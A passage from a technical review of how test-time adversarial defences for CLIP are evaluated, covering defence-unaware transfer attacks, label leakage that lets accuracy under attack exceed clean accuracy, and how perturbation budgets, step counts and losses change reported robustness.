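The last column cannot rank the defences, because only MAC faced an attack designed for it, though Kim and Um cite the column as evidence that MAC is more robust than TTC. It does show that an attacker who aims at MAC loses almost no effectiveness if the target turns out to be something else. Averaged over the four defended systems, robust accuracy is 28.8% for images aimed at plain CLIP and 21.5% for images aimed at MAC. An attacker who knew only that the target was one of these four would therefore do better to aim at MAC than at plain CLIP. However, R-TPT's score barely moved, so hiding the choice of defence does offer some protection.

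Even an inexact copy of the defence can also help the attacker. Hedge Defense normally takes 20 steps, but Croce and colleagues designed their attack around a five-step version. Against the full defence on three base models, images computed on the base model left robust accuracy at 65.9%, 65.5% and 54.1%, while images computed on the five-step version left it at 61.1%, 59.6% and 45.8%.

Some attacks need no knowledge of the model or the defence. Croce and colleagues attacked Anti-Adversary with a method that uses only the predicted labels and sends up to 10,000 queries per image. Robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. This kind of attack is much easier for a deployer to obstruct. At the 0.58 seconds per image that Sheng and colleagues measured for R-TPT, 10,000 queries would take more than an hour and a half, and a service can limit how many it accepts. Keeping the defence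 secret therefore helps more when the service also limits queries.

Keeping a model's weights private may protect it more than keeping a defence procedure private, at least if the deployer has fine-tuned the model on attacked images. On the fine-grained datasets in Nie and colleagues' AutoAttack test, attack images computed on plain CLIP cut plain CLIP's accuracy from 76.2% to 0.0%, but cut FARE's only from 59.7% to 55.2%. A defence-unaware attack also relies on images transferring from plain CLIP, but when the defence leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, the attacker already has the right encoder. FARE's developers have published weights, so a deployer would need to fine-tune a model privately to gain this advantage, and would lose clean accuracy by doing so.

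Keeping a defence secret seems useful as extra protection, but not as the main protection. Secrecy helps most against attackers who target many services at once, and least against one who can read the literature and is targeting a particular system. A score that depends on secrecy should be labelled "defence-unaware" wherever it appears, including in a paper's title and abstract if those claim robustness.

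### The comparison that would settle it

The decisive experiment for a given defence would use the same images and captions throughout. Researchers would measure the clean accuracy of the base model and the defended system, then attack the defended system twice, once through the base model alone and once through the complete defence. They would report accuracy under each attack separately, along with the share of images classified correctly under both. If that share is well above the base model's robust accuracy, the defence works even when the attacker knows about it. If accuracy is high only under the first attack, the difference between the two results measures how much the defence depends on the attacker not knowing about it.

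The second attack would have to lower the score more than the first, and the researchers would keep adding steps and random draws until the score stopped falling. They would also run a label-only attack as a check, since bad gradients cannot affect it. They should run the same tests on two baselines, strong random noise and plain averaging over altered copies.

R-TPT is an obvious candidate because many papers use it as a baseline and neither Su and Balogh nor Kim and Um designed an attack against it. At 0.58 seconds per pass, 100 attack steps on 1,000 images would take about 16 hours on one graphics card, not counting the time to compute gradients. Averaging each step over 20 random draws would raise that to about two weeks, or less than two days on eight cards.

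## When accuracy under attack exceeds accuracy on clean images

Some of the newest test-time defences for CLIP are more accurate on attacked images than on the originals. Li and colleagues published one of them, adaptive geodesic correction (AGC), in May 2026. With ViT-B/32, AGC correctly classifies 30.0% of EuroSAT's clean images and 93.4% of the same images after PGD-100 has altered them by up to 4/255. EuroSAT has 8,100 test images, so at least 5,100 of the images that AGC misclassified when clean were classified correctly after the attack.

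Directional bias-guided defence (DBD), which Liu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, behaves the same way. The table gives accuracy for both defences with ViT-B/32 under the same kind of attack.

| Dataset | AGC, clean | AGC, attacked | DBD, clean | DBD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 92.2 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 99.0 |
| Pets | 84.1 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 96.2 |
| Cars | 62.2 | 87.4 | 63.7 | 91.2 |
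| Flowers | 63.1 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 94.7 |
| Aircraft | 19.9 | 56.1 | 22.4 | 66.3 |
| DTD | 41.2 | 71.2 | 51.5 | 88.3 |
| EuroSAT | 30.0 | 93.4 | 41.7 | 92.6 |
| UCF101 | 60.5 | 91.3 | 65.3 | 92.2 |
| Average | 56.7 | 82.9 | 61.7 | 90.1 |

Over the ten datasets that Liu and colleagues use, which include SUN397 and Food101, DBD averages 64.1% clean and 91.3% under attack.

A system's worst-case robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, so none of the scores under attack in the table is a worst case. But the attack cuts plain CLIP's accuracy to 0.0%, so it isn't weak in the usual sense.

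Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy because of label leakage. The attacker computes each perturbation from the image's true label, so the perturbation contains information about that label that the defence can recover.

### How the label gets into the image

PGD pushes an image's embedding away from the caption of the true class even when CLIP already misclassifies the clean image, because the loss depends on the true label and can keep rising after the answer is wrong.

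A defender who crops, blurs, warps or adds noise to an attacked image also weakens the perturbation, so the embedding moves part of the way back to where it was before the attack. A clean image has no perturbation to weaken, so the embeddings of its altered copies scatter around the original. Measurements by Malik, Naseer and Khan fit this account, since strong noise moved the embeddings of attacked images much further than those of clean ones.

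The average embedding of the altered copies is called the anchor. For an attacked image with embedding f, the direction from f to the anchor is roughly the reverse of the attack. AGC, DBD and several related defences follow it:

f′ = f + α · (anchor − f)

With α = 1, the result is the anchor. With α > 1, the defence extrapolates past the anchor in the same direction.

A simple model makes clear why this can beat clean accuracy. Let c be the clean embedding and v the shift that the attack adds, and suppose that altering the image removes a share ρ of the shift. Then f = c + v, the anchor is c + (1 − ρ)v, and

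f′ = c + (1 − αρ) · v

When α = 1/ρ, the shift cancels and CLIP gives its original answer, whether right or wrong. When α is larger, the factor in front of v is negative, so the image ends up past its starting point in the direction opposite to the attack. This brings it closer to the true class, because the attack had pushed it away from that class.

### A worked example with three classes

In a two-dimensional example, the caption embeddings are forest at (1, 0), river at (0, 1) and highway at (−1, 0). CLIP picks the caption whose embedding has the highest dot product with the image's, which is also the one with the highest cosine because the caption embeddings all have length 1. A satellite photograph of a forest has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product is 0.8 with river and 0.6 with forest, so CLIP wrongly picks river.

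PGD lowers the forest score and moves the embedding to (−0.8, 0.6). Altering the image undoes half of the shift.

| Stage | Embedding | Forest | River | Highway | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 | River |
| After the attack | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Highway |
| Defence, α = 1 (anchor) | (−0.1, 0.7) | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | River |
| Defence, α = 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 | River |
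| Defence, α = 2.5 | (0.95, 0.85) | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.95 | Forest |

The answer becomes correct once α exceeds about 2.33. The same defence fails on the clean photograph. If the copies of the clean image average (0.61, 0.79), for example, a step of 2.5 reaches only (0.625, 0.775), which is still classified as river.

### How AGC and DBD choose the step

Extrapolating from a clean image can spoil a right answer, so both defences try to take the long step only on attacked images.

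AGC makes 32 copies with random changes of perspective, as if the camera had moved. CLIP compares only the directions of embeddings, so AGC moves along the arc from the original direction to the anchor's, and a multiple β of that arc plays the role of α:

β = 0.45 + 1.80 · dev^0.9 · rel

Here dev is one minus the average cosine similarity between the original and the copies, and rel measures how closely the copies agree with one another, from 0 to 1. With rel at 0.95, a dev of 0.1 gives β = 0.67, which stops short of the anchor, and a dev of 0.5 gives β = 1.37, which goes past it.

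DBD makes 31 copies of the image using random crops, coarser colour levels, JPEG compression, noise and blurring, and keeps the 16 with the most confident predictions. It then averages the cosine similarity between each copy's shift and the mean shift. If the average is above 0.8, meaning the copies have moved in nearly the same direction, DBD uses α = 2.5. Otherwise it uses α = 1.

Most of the gain comes from going past the anchor. When Liu and colleagues applied the same step to every image, robust accuracy averaged over fifteen datasets and three attack settings was 34.8% at α = 1 and 92.1% at α = 2.5. On the eight datasets, AGC reaches 82.9%, while averaging CLIP's predictions over copies altered in the same way reaches 40.0%.

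The direction DBD estimates is also accurate. On five datasets, Liu and colleagues found that it had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.96 with the true direction back to the clean embedding, and 0.89 to 0.93 with the direction to the centre of the true class. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a cosine near zero.

Liu and colleagues also tried each kind of alteration alone, with the long step on every image. Coarser colour levels gave 24.1% clean accuracy and 82.4% robust accuracy. The other four gave 36% to 56% clean accuracy and 85% to 91% robust accuracy. A system that recognises only a quarter of clean images is unlikely to recognise four fifths of attacked ones from what they depict, so most of the information must come from the perturbation.

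Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that CLIP has a "strong self-correction ability" under suitable alterations. If so, AGC should also correct many of CLIP's mistakes on clean images, but its clean accuracy is slightly lower than plain CLIP's (56.7% against 57.4%), and almost six points lower on EuroSAT. Li and colleagues also chose the change of perspective because, on attacked images, it most raised the true class's score relative to the highest-scoring wrong class. That criterion favours whichever alteration best reverses the attack.

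### Tests of the explanation

Liu and colleagues tested two predictions of the label leakage explanation. The surplus accuracy under attack should come from images that CLIP misclassifies when clean, and it should shrink when the attacker stops using the true label.

They first split the images by whether plain CLIP classified the clean version correctly. The results are for ViT-B/16 under PGD-100 at 4/255. The last two columns show each group's accuracy multiplied by its share of the dataset, and they add up to DBD's robust accuracy.

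| Dataset | Plain CLIP, clean | DBD on initially right images | DBD on initially wrong images | Points from right images | Points from wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 94.2 | 99.6 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 5.6 |
| Pets | 90.3 | 97.8 | 90.1 | 88.3 | 8.7 |
| Flowers | 73.0 | 99.1 | 93.1 | 72.4 | 25.1 |
| DTD | 53.2 | 99.0 | 84.6 | 52.7 | 39.6 |
| UCF101 | 67.0 | 98.7 | 90.1 | 66.2 | 29.7 |

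Images that were initially classified correctly bring DBD almost to plain CLIP's clean accuracy, so all of the surplus comes from images that were initially misclassified. The surplus therefore tends to be largest on hard datasets such as DTD, where CLIP gets nearly half of the images wrong and an attack can correct many of its answers.

**Predicted labels.** Liu and colleagues then ran PGD with CLIP's own prediction in place of the true label. Over six datasets, DBD's robust accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 67.5% for plain CLIP on clean images. With true labels it had been 92.4% on the same six. (They give the budget as 4/255 in one place and 1/255 in another, but a separate Caltech101 test at 4/255 has matching results, so 4/255 is probably right.)

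The mechanism predicts this outcome. When CLIP is right, the predicted and true labels match, so using either one produces the same attack. When CLIP is wrong, an attack that uses the predicted label pushes the embedding away from the wrong class, and DBD's step moves it back. DBD should therefore recover CLIP's original answers, including the mistakes. On the five datasets in the table, DBD's accuracy with predicted labels averages 74.9%, and images that CLIP initially classified correctly contribute 74.7 points of that average.

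The choice of loss makes little difference. On Caltech101, a margin loss, which compares the labelled class with the highest-scoring other class, gave 99.8% with true labels and 94.2% with predicted ones. Cross-entropy gave 99.4% and 94.1%.

**AutoAttack.** DBD scored 69.8% under AutoAttack on the six datasets, so even a stronger attack on plain CLIP did not bring it below plain CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5%. The surplus did shrink, however. DBD's own clean accuracy on these datasets is 68.6%, about one point lower than its AutoAttack score, whereas under PGD-100 the surplus was about 24 points. (Liu and colleagues lowered DBD's threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 for the AutoAttack test, so its clean accuracy there may differ slightly.)

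This is likely because AutoAttack skips images that the model already misclassifies, so it leaves no trace of the true label in them. DBD recovers nearly all of CLIP's answers on the images that AutoAttack alters. Su and Balogh found the same with ATAC, which also corrects an image's embedding using altered copies. On six datasets, ATAC scored 60.2% under AutoAttack, close to its clean accuracy of 59.1%.

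**Other attacks on plain CLIP.** Su and Balogh had proposed much the same explanation in 2025, describing it as a flaw in untargeted attacks. They tested it by changing how much the attack depends on the true label. The averages below cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, Flowers, Aircraft and DTD, and use ViT-B/32 and a budget of 4/255 unless otherwise stated.

| Attack on plain CLIP | Plain CLIP | ATAC |
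|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 58.1 |
| PGD with a budget of 127.5/255 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| PGD, stopping at the first wrong answer | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| Moving the embedding away from the original, without a label | 10.0 | 37.5 |
| Steering towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2 | 35.4 |

ATAC does best against the largest perturbation, because PGD uses the extra room to push harder against the true label.

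The targeted attack, in the last row, is more useful for judging the defence. It uses only the public model and is almost as effective as ordinary PGD against plain CLIP, but it cuts ATAC's accuracy by more than half. Reversing the attack leads away from the target class but does little to identify the true one. So ordinary PGD is a poor test of ATAC even if the attacker knows nothing about the defence.

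Su and Balogh write that the surplus "completely disappears" once the attack uses less label information. It does disappear on average, but on DTD, ATAC's accuracy was still 49.7% under the early-stopped attack, compared with 38.5% on clean images.

### Counting the leaked answers

Malik, Aremu and colleagues measured the leakage directly in an appendix to *ReACT-CLIP*, published in August 2026. They count an image as leaked if plain CLIP misclassifies the clean version but the defended system classifies the attacked version correctly. They tested AOM, which applies the extrapolation formula to every image, and Defend-CLIP, which applies it only when a drift test suggests an attack. Both form the anchor from copies of the image with added Gaussian noise.

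The tests covered ViT-B/32 on twelve datasets with 142,606 images in total. Malik, Aremu and colleagues attacked every image at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, while varying the strength of the noise and raising α from 0 to 2.4. The counts followed the pattern that the mechanism predicts:

- At α = 0 there was no leakage, because the attack alone never produces a right answer.
- As α rose, leakage grew sharply. At its peak, the defence turned about two thirds of the initially wrong images into right answers. CLIP misclassifies roughly a third of the images, so that is around 30,000.
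- Leakage was highest at a middling noise strength. Weak noise barely moved the embedding, and very strong noise wiped out the trace. Stronger attacks needed more noise to reach the peak.

When Defend-CLIP's correction was also applied to the same misclassified images without an attack, only a handful became correct at any noise strength. This is the best evidence in the appendix, because only the attack differs between the two runs.

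Leakage had a large effect on the headline scores. With α = 2.4, robust accuracy was 73.5%, 81.9%, 80.6% and 85.3% at perturbation budgets of 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. All four scores exceed plain CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5%, and the highest came under the largest perturbation.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues rescored the same runs, counting only images that plain CLIP had initially classified correctly, and no setting exceeded 66.5%. The scoring rule guarantees this limit because only 66.5% of the images can be counted as correct, although the researchers present it as a sign that the leakage is gone. The control without an attack is much better evidence.

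At Defend-CLIP's published settings, where the step size α is only 1.2, leakage added 3.7 points to accuracy under attack at 1/255, 4.5 points at 4/255 and 0.5 points at 16/255. A small step therefore inflates the score without raising it above clean accuracy, so a score that looks plausible can also include leaked answers.

Leakage can also mislead developers choosing settings. Under the leaky scoring, robust accuracy kept rising with α, so a search would pick the largest value tried. Li and colleagues tuned AGC on the average of clean and robust accuracy for three of the test datasets and found that the best maximum step was 2.1 to 2.6 times the distance to the anchor. A score without leaked answers might have favoured a different step.

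### Label leaking before CLIP

Researchers had seen a similar effect years earlier in adversarial training. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes ImageNet models that were trained on images from the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, and were then more accurate on test images from the same attack than on clean images. The paper calls this effect "label leaking". It disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, so the paper advises against evaluating robustness with one-step attacks that use it.

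Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy even when the attack does not use the true labels. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports this on CIFAR-10 and attributes it to training on one-step attacks. After such training, the direction meant to raise the loss could lower it instead.

Models trained on attacked images can learn to recognise the attack pattern, but CLIP has had no such training. AGC and DBD recover the label from how CLIP's embedding moves when the image changes, which is why accuracy under attack also exceeds clean accuracy with a 100-step attack.

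### Useful information or an artefact?

Liu and colleagues regard the higher accuracy under attack as a discovery. They write that "adversarial perturbations inherently encode directional priors about the true decision boundary" and that DBD "genuinely corrects errors" by using them. A defence can legitimately use anything in its input. If attackers ran untargeted PGD on plain CLIP and never checked the result, DBD would classify about nine in ten of their images correctly.

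Malik, Aremu and colleagues call the surplus a reporting artefact. They argue that an attacker has no reason to alter an image that CLIP already misclassifies, and that the defence then gets credit for restoring a correct prediction that CLIP never made.

The two sides largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether "robust accuracy" should mean accuracy after one particular attack or accuracy that an attacker cannot easily lower. The critics are right under the second meaning, which is the usual one. DBD's robust accuracy cannot be 91.3%, because an attacker could reduce its accuracy to 64.1% by leaving the images unchanged.

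Using true labels in the test is realistic, because an attacker who wants a system to misclassify a photograph of a forest can usually see that it is a forest. It is less realistic to assume that the attacker would take 100 steps to alter a photograph that CLIP already misclassifies as a river, since doing so helps the defended system classify it correctly.

DBD's results support a narrower claim, that ordinary PGD leaves an easily detected trace. But detecting an attack is different from classifying images correctly by what they show, and a system needs to do the second when the attacker changes method.

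### Comparing the remedies

Liu and colleagues ran enough tests of DBD with ViT-B/16 on Caltech101 to compare the main remedies on that dataset. The figure for images that were initially classified correctly comes from the split above.

| Test | DBD's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.8 |
| PGD-100 on plain CLIP, true labels | 99.4 |
| The same, counting only images CLIP first got right | 93.8 |
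| PGD-100 on plain CLIP, predicted labels | 94.1 |
| AutoAttack on plain CLIP | 94.8 |
| PGD-100 on the whole system | 1.3 |

Malik, Aremu and colleagues attack only correctly classified images, which takes little compute. This removes the leaked answers as they define them, but a perturbation can still help the defence on images that CLIP classified correctly before the attack.

In their own results, AOM was more accurate under attack than on clean images, though it stayed below plain CLIP's clean accuracy. Under this rule, AOM scored 50.6% on clean images and 55.9% under PGD-10 at 1/255. On nine of the datasets, it scored 51.9% on clean images and 61.1% under PGD-100 at 4/255. AOM extrapolates on every image, which spoils many right answers on clean images because the direction to the anchor is unreliable there. On an attacked image, that direction reliably leads back to CLIP's original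 answer.

A stricter rule would count an image as robust only if the *defended system* classifies both the original and the attacked version correctly. It needs no extra computation because researchers already run the defence on the clean images. It would cap AOM's score at 50.6% in the first comparison.

Attacking predicted labels instead of true ones gives DBD nearly the same score as counting only images classified correctly before the attack. It can also raise other systems' scores, because pushing an image away from a wrong prediction sometimes moves it into the right class. With predicted labels, plain CLIP kept 2.9% accuracy on the six datasets, and R-TPT scored 51.3%, about three points more than with true labels. A fair comparison should therefore also include true-label results, with the unaltered version of each image counted among the attacks.

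**Attacking the defended system** is the only remedy in the table that tests the defence against an attacker who adapts to it. Liu and colleagues computed approximate gradients through all of DBD and averaged them over its random choices. Accuracy fell to 1.3% with ViT-B/16 at 4/255, and to 50.8% with ResNet-50 at 1/255 and ten steps.

About 81% of the attacked images still scored above the threshold of 0.8, so DBD could still find the shared direction it looks for. But that direction now pointed away from the true class, so DBD's long step moved the images further from that class. Liu and colleagues note that the score could still be used to detect such attacks. A deployer could then refuse to classify suspicious images, though the attacker would still have prevented a correct answer. To avoid detection, an attacker could also add a loss term that lowers the score, as Su and Balogh did in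 one of their attacks on ATAC.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues' defence, ReACT-CLIP, uses the same extrapolation formula with α = 2.0 and adjusts the noise to each image. Its robust accuracy of about 60% excludes leaked answers, but it was measured only with attacks that targeted plain CLIP.

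## How large a perturbation to allow

Most of the robust scores given so far come from attacks at 4/255, but a different budget can reverse the order of two defences. Malik, Aremu and colleagues tested PMG-AFT, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images, and MAC, a test-time defence, on twelve datasets. PMG-AFT scored higher than MAC at 1/255 (30.7% against 23.7%) but lower at 4/255 (5.6% against 33.3%).

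The number before the slash is the maximum change in brightness levels, so a pixel value of 120 can end up between 119 and 121 at 1/255, and between 112 and 128 at 8/255.

| Budget | Share of the brightness range | Largest ℓ2 change, 224×224 image | Largest ℓ2 change, 64×64 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 2/255 | 0.8% | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 12.2 | 3.5 |

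One level, or 1/255, is the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. An attack that works with decimals can also change a value by 0.4 levels, for example, but saving the image rounds that change to zero. With a limit of 1/255, rounding leaves only three choices per value, so an attack may lose some of its effect. With a limit of 4/255, it leaves nine, and rounding matters less.

### Where the usual budgets come from

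Papers mostly take their budgets from earlier papers. The supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* uses 1/255 for one of its attacks and cites TeCoA and PMG-AFT as precedents. Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE at 2/255 and 4/255. Sheng and colleagues used 1/255 against ResNet-50 and 4/255 against the larger ViT backbones. Liu and colleagues adopted the same two settings from them and called them low-strength and high-strength attacks. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, is 8/255.

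Backbones cannot be compared when each is attacked with a different perturbation budget. In Liu and colleagues' tests on ten datasets, the attack on ResNet-50 had a quarter of the budget and a tenth of the steps of the attack on ViT-B/32. R-TPT has 46.8% robust accuracy with ResNet-50 and 38.1% with ViT-B/32, and TeCoA has 24.2% and 11.4%. Because the attacks differed, these results do not show that ResNet-50 is more robust.

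### The same budget on images of different sizes

A perturbation's ℓ2 norm is largest when every value changes by the full budget ε. For n values, this maximum is ε · √n, or about 6.1 for a CLIP input at ε = 4/255. An original 64×64 EuroSAT tile has only 12,288 values, so its maximum at the same budget is about 1.7.

CLIP needs a 224×224 input, so a 64×64 tile has to be enlarged 3.5 times in each direction. An attacker who perturbs the enlarged image can adjust about twelve times as many values and add finer detail than the original tile could contain.

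The gradient shows why this helps the attacker. For a small budget ε, the loss can rise by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Each value in the original tile affects a patch of values in the enlarged one, so its gradient is a weighted sum of theirs, and gradients with opposite signs partly cancel. If the enlargement only averages neighbouring values, the sum of absolute entries for the original tile therefore cannot exceed the sum for the enlarged one.

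An attack on the enlarged image is realistic if the attacker can upload a file of that size, but too pessimistic for a system that reads raw tiles from a satellite feed. The problem is smaller for large photographs, which the software shrinks, because an attacker can reproduce almost any change to the smaller version by changing neighbouring pixel values in the original together.

A budget of 1/255 is also larger than it seems next to the CIFAR-10 standard of 8/255, because the images are bigger. Changing every value of a 32×32 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.7. On a 224×224 image, a change of about 1.1/255 per value gives the same norm. This may help explain why such a small budget is enough to break CLIP, though it doesn't make ℓ2 the better measure.

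### Arguments for small and large budgets

The allowed perturbation should be small mainly so that the altered image still plainly shows the same thing. Nobody would notice a change of one intensity level, but a change of eight may appear as faint grain in a clear sky.

Small budgets also separate fine-tuned models better. At 1/255, Malik, Aremu and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 22.8% for FARE, 26.4% for TeCoA and 30.7% for PMG-AFT. At 8/255, all three scored below 0.5%, too low to distinguish them. The models' clean scores match those the TTC supplement lists for versions fine-tuned at 1/255, so the larger budgets also far exceed what the models were trained to resist.

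Plain CLIP keeps only 3.4% accuracy at a budget of 1/255 and 0.1% at 4/255. Because it fails at every commonly used budget, it doesn't help in choosing one. Finding where it starts to fail would require perturbations smaller than 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store.

The argument for large budgets is that a defender doesn't know what budget an attacker will use. Malik, Aremu and colleagues criticise developers for fixing a defence's settings in advance, often for a narrow range of attacks. They tested defences that correct an image's embedding using the average embedding of noisy copies. These defences needed little noise against weak attacks and more against strong ones, so no single noise level suited every budget. Tuning and testing a defence only at 4/255 could hide this weakness.

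An attack also doesn't have to be invisible if no person will see the image, as with an automatic filter. But it must still leave the true class unchanged, and a perturbation of 32/255 can change each pixel value by about an eighth of its full range.

### What a curve adds

Plotting accuracy against ε avoids having to pick one perturbation budget. The table shows some of Malik, Aremu and colleagues' results for ViT-B/32 under PGD-10. SS-TPT, by Kim and Um, is the successor to R-TPT.

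| System | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 43.2 | 26.4 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 45.7 | 30.7 | 5.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 54.4 | 22.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| SS-TPT | 63.3 | 55.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 |
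| MAC | 66.1 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 58.9 |

The reversal between PMG-AFT and MAC comes partly from different tests. PMG-AFT's scores are so low that the attack must have run through its own weights, while MAC was tested on adversarial images computed on plain CLIP. But the order also changes among test-time defences tested against the same kind of attack. TTC scores nine points higher than MAC at 1/255 but ten points lower at 4/255. SS-TPT is ahead of Defend-CLIP at 1/255, behind at 4/255 and 8/255, and ahead again at 16/255.

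A curve also shows the ε at which a model has lost half of its clean accuracy, a summary that doesn't depend on the choice of budget. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives roughly 0.9/255 for FARE, 1.7/255 for TeCoA and 1.9/255 for PMG-AFT. These estimates are rough because there are so few points, but they suggest measuring fine-tuned models at 2/255 and 3/255 as well, where much of the decline happens.

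Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, in *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, plotted such a curve for ImageNet at 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255. They compared ordinary test images with randomly altered ones, as in data augmentation, and found that TeCoA's accuracy fell faster on the altered images than on the ordinary ones as ε grew, while their own fine-tuning method kept the two curves closer together. Testing at a single budget could not have shown this difference in slope.

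### How ReACT-CLIP keeps its score near 60%

ReACT-CLIP is the only system in the table whose accuracy barely changes from 1/255 to 32/255. It estimates from each image how strong a correction to apply. It adds weak noise to one copy and stronger noise to another, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and measures how far the embedding moves each time. The relative increase is

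r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

This tends to grow with the attack's budget. ReACT-CLIP then makes ten noisy copies of the image, using a noise level of

σ = 0.03 + 0.042 · r

and moves the image's embedding twice the distance to their average embedding. An r of 1 gives a noise level of 0.072, and an r of 3 gives 0.156. Malik, Aremu and colleagues fitted the two constants to attacks on Caltech256 at four budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, so the results at 32/255 lie outside the range they used.

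The correction runs only if r + J is at least 0.7, where J measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change after a mild alteration such as a slight blur and colour shift. J helps most with weak attacks, which are often hard to distinguish from clean images using r alone. Adding J raised the share of clean images left uncorrected from 74.2% to 95.4%.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues credit adaptive noise with a gain of 49.9 points at 16/255, but their comparison seems to change the step length as well. The row without adaptive noise has the same scores as Defend-CLIP, which moves the embedding only 1.2 times the distance to the average. With adaptive noise and that shorter step, ReACT-CLIP scored 40.2%, compared with 10.6% for Defend-CLIP and 59.8% for the full method. Adaptive noise therefore accounts for about 30 points of the gain and the longer step for about 20.

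### When a larger budget gives a higher score

Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as ε increases, but ReACT-CLIP's score rises from 58.5% at ε = 1/255 to 61.0% at ε = 4/255, and MAC's rises from 23.7% to 33.3%. MAC's score rises on ten of the twelve datasets, including Pets, where it goes from 16.4% to 39.7%.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues explain that their method, ReACT-CLIP, leaves some weak attacks uncorrected because they are harder to tell from clean images. Their detection figures support this, since the test missed 6.8% of attacked images at 1/255 and 0.2% at 4/255. They attacked only the two thirds of images that plain CLIP classifies correctly, so the misses at 1/255 come to about 4.5% of all images, more than enough to account for a rise of 2.6 points. With r alone, the test missed 14.9% at 1/255, and the rise was also larger, from 53.8% to 61.8%.

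They offer no explanation for MAC. It adjusts its counterattacks to how corrupted an image seems, so it may respond too weakly to small perturbations that still fool CLIP.

In their appendix on label leakage, they treat a score that rises with the attack's strength as a symptom of faulty measurement. Leakage in their sense can't explain the rise in their main results, since they never attacked images that CLIP already gets wrong, but the same reasoning applies. Their explanation in effect describes a better attack. An attacker allowed 4/255 can use the 1/255 image, which fools CLIP and is less likely to trigger the correction.

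ReACT-CLIP's worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 58.5% at every budget from 1/255 upwards, and MAC's is at most 23.7% at 4/255. This correction nearly eliminates MAC's ten-point lead over TTC at 4/255, where TTC scores 23.3%.

Researchers who have tested several budgets can compute a stricter score without running more attacks by taking each image's worst result at any tested budget up to ε. This score is never higher than the score at ε alone, and it never rises as ε increases. It can be lower because an attack at 1/255 and one at 4/255 may succeed on different images.

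ReACT-CLIP's accuracy falls by only one point between 8/255 and 32/255, even though the perturbation limit quadruples. Carlini and colleagues' argument about uniform grey images guarantees that the true curve collapses by 127.5/255 at the latest. ReACT-CLIP is less likely to be nearly immune than to be facing an attack that uses the larger perturbation to push plain CLIP further from the correct answer, which ReACT-CLIP can detect and reverse.

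### Steps, step size and loss

More attack steps can also raise the score. Malik, Aremu and colleagues ran four attacks at 4/255 on nine of their datasets, computing every attack on plain CLIP. The PGD-10 averages below are calculated from their results for the individual datasets. C&W (Carlini and Wagner) uses a different loss from PGD's usual cross-entropy.

| Defence | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | C&W, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
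|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 23.4 | 31.3 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| SS-TPT | 36.9 | 41.1 | 34.3 | 37.1 |
| AOM | 50.9 | 61.1 | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| MAC | 33.2 | 48.6 | 32.5 | 34.8 |
| Defend-CLIP | 48.0 | 58.0 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 60.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.8 |

Every defence does better against 100 steps than against ten, with MAC gaining 15 points, so PGD-100 is not the stricter test for these defences, despite its reputation. More steps would normally strengthen an attack on the defended system, but here they only make plain CLIP more wrong. Malik, Aremu and colleagues found that r was somewhat larger after 100 steps than after ten at the same budget, which suggests that longer attacks leave a clearer trace.

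A one-step attack can reduce accuracy more than AutoAttack does. Liu and colleagues attacked ViT-B/16 at 4/255 on six datasets with the one-step fast gradient sign method. The attack was weak against plain CLIP, which still classified roughly one image in eight correctly, but it cut R-TPT's accuracy to 38.9%, compared with 45.0% under AutoAttack and about 48% under PGD-100. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* had already found, on ordinary classifiers, that one-step perturbations transfer to other models better than multi-step ones.

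R-TPT kept 59.5% accuracy against FAB, close to its clean accuracy of 64.6%. FAB's minimal perturbations barely cross the decision boundary, so they are easy to undo. An attack's strength therefore depends on the system that receives the images.

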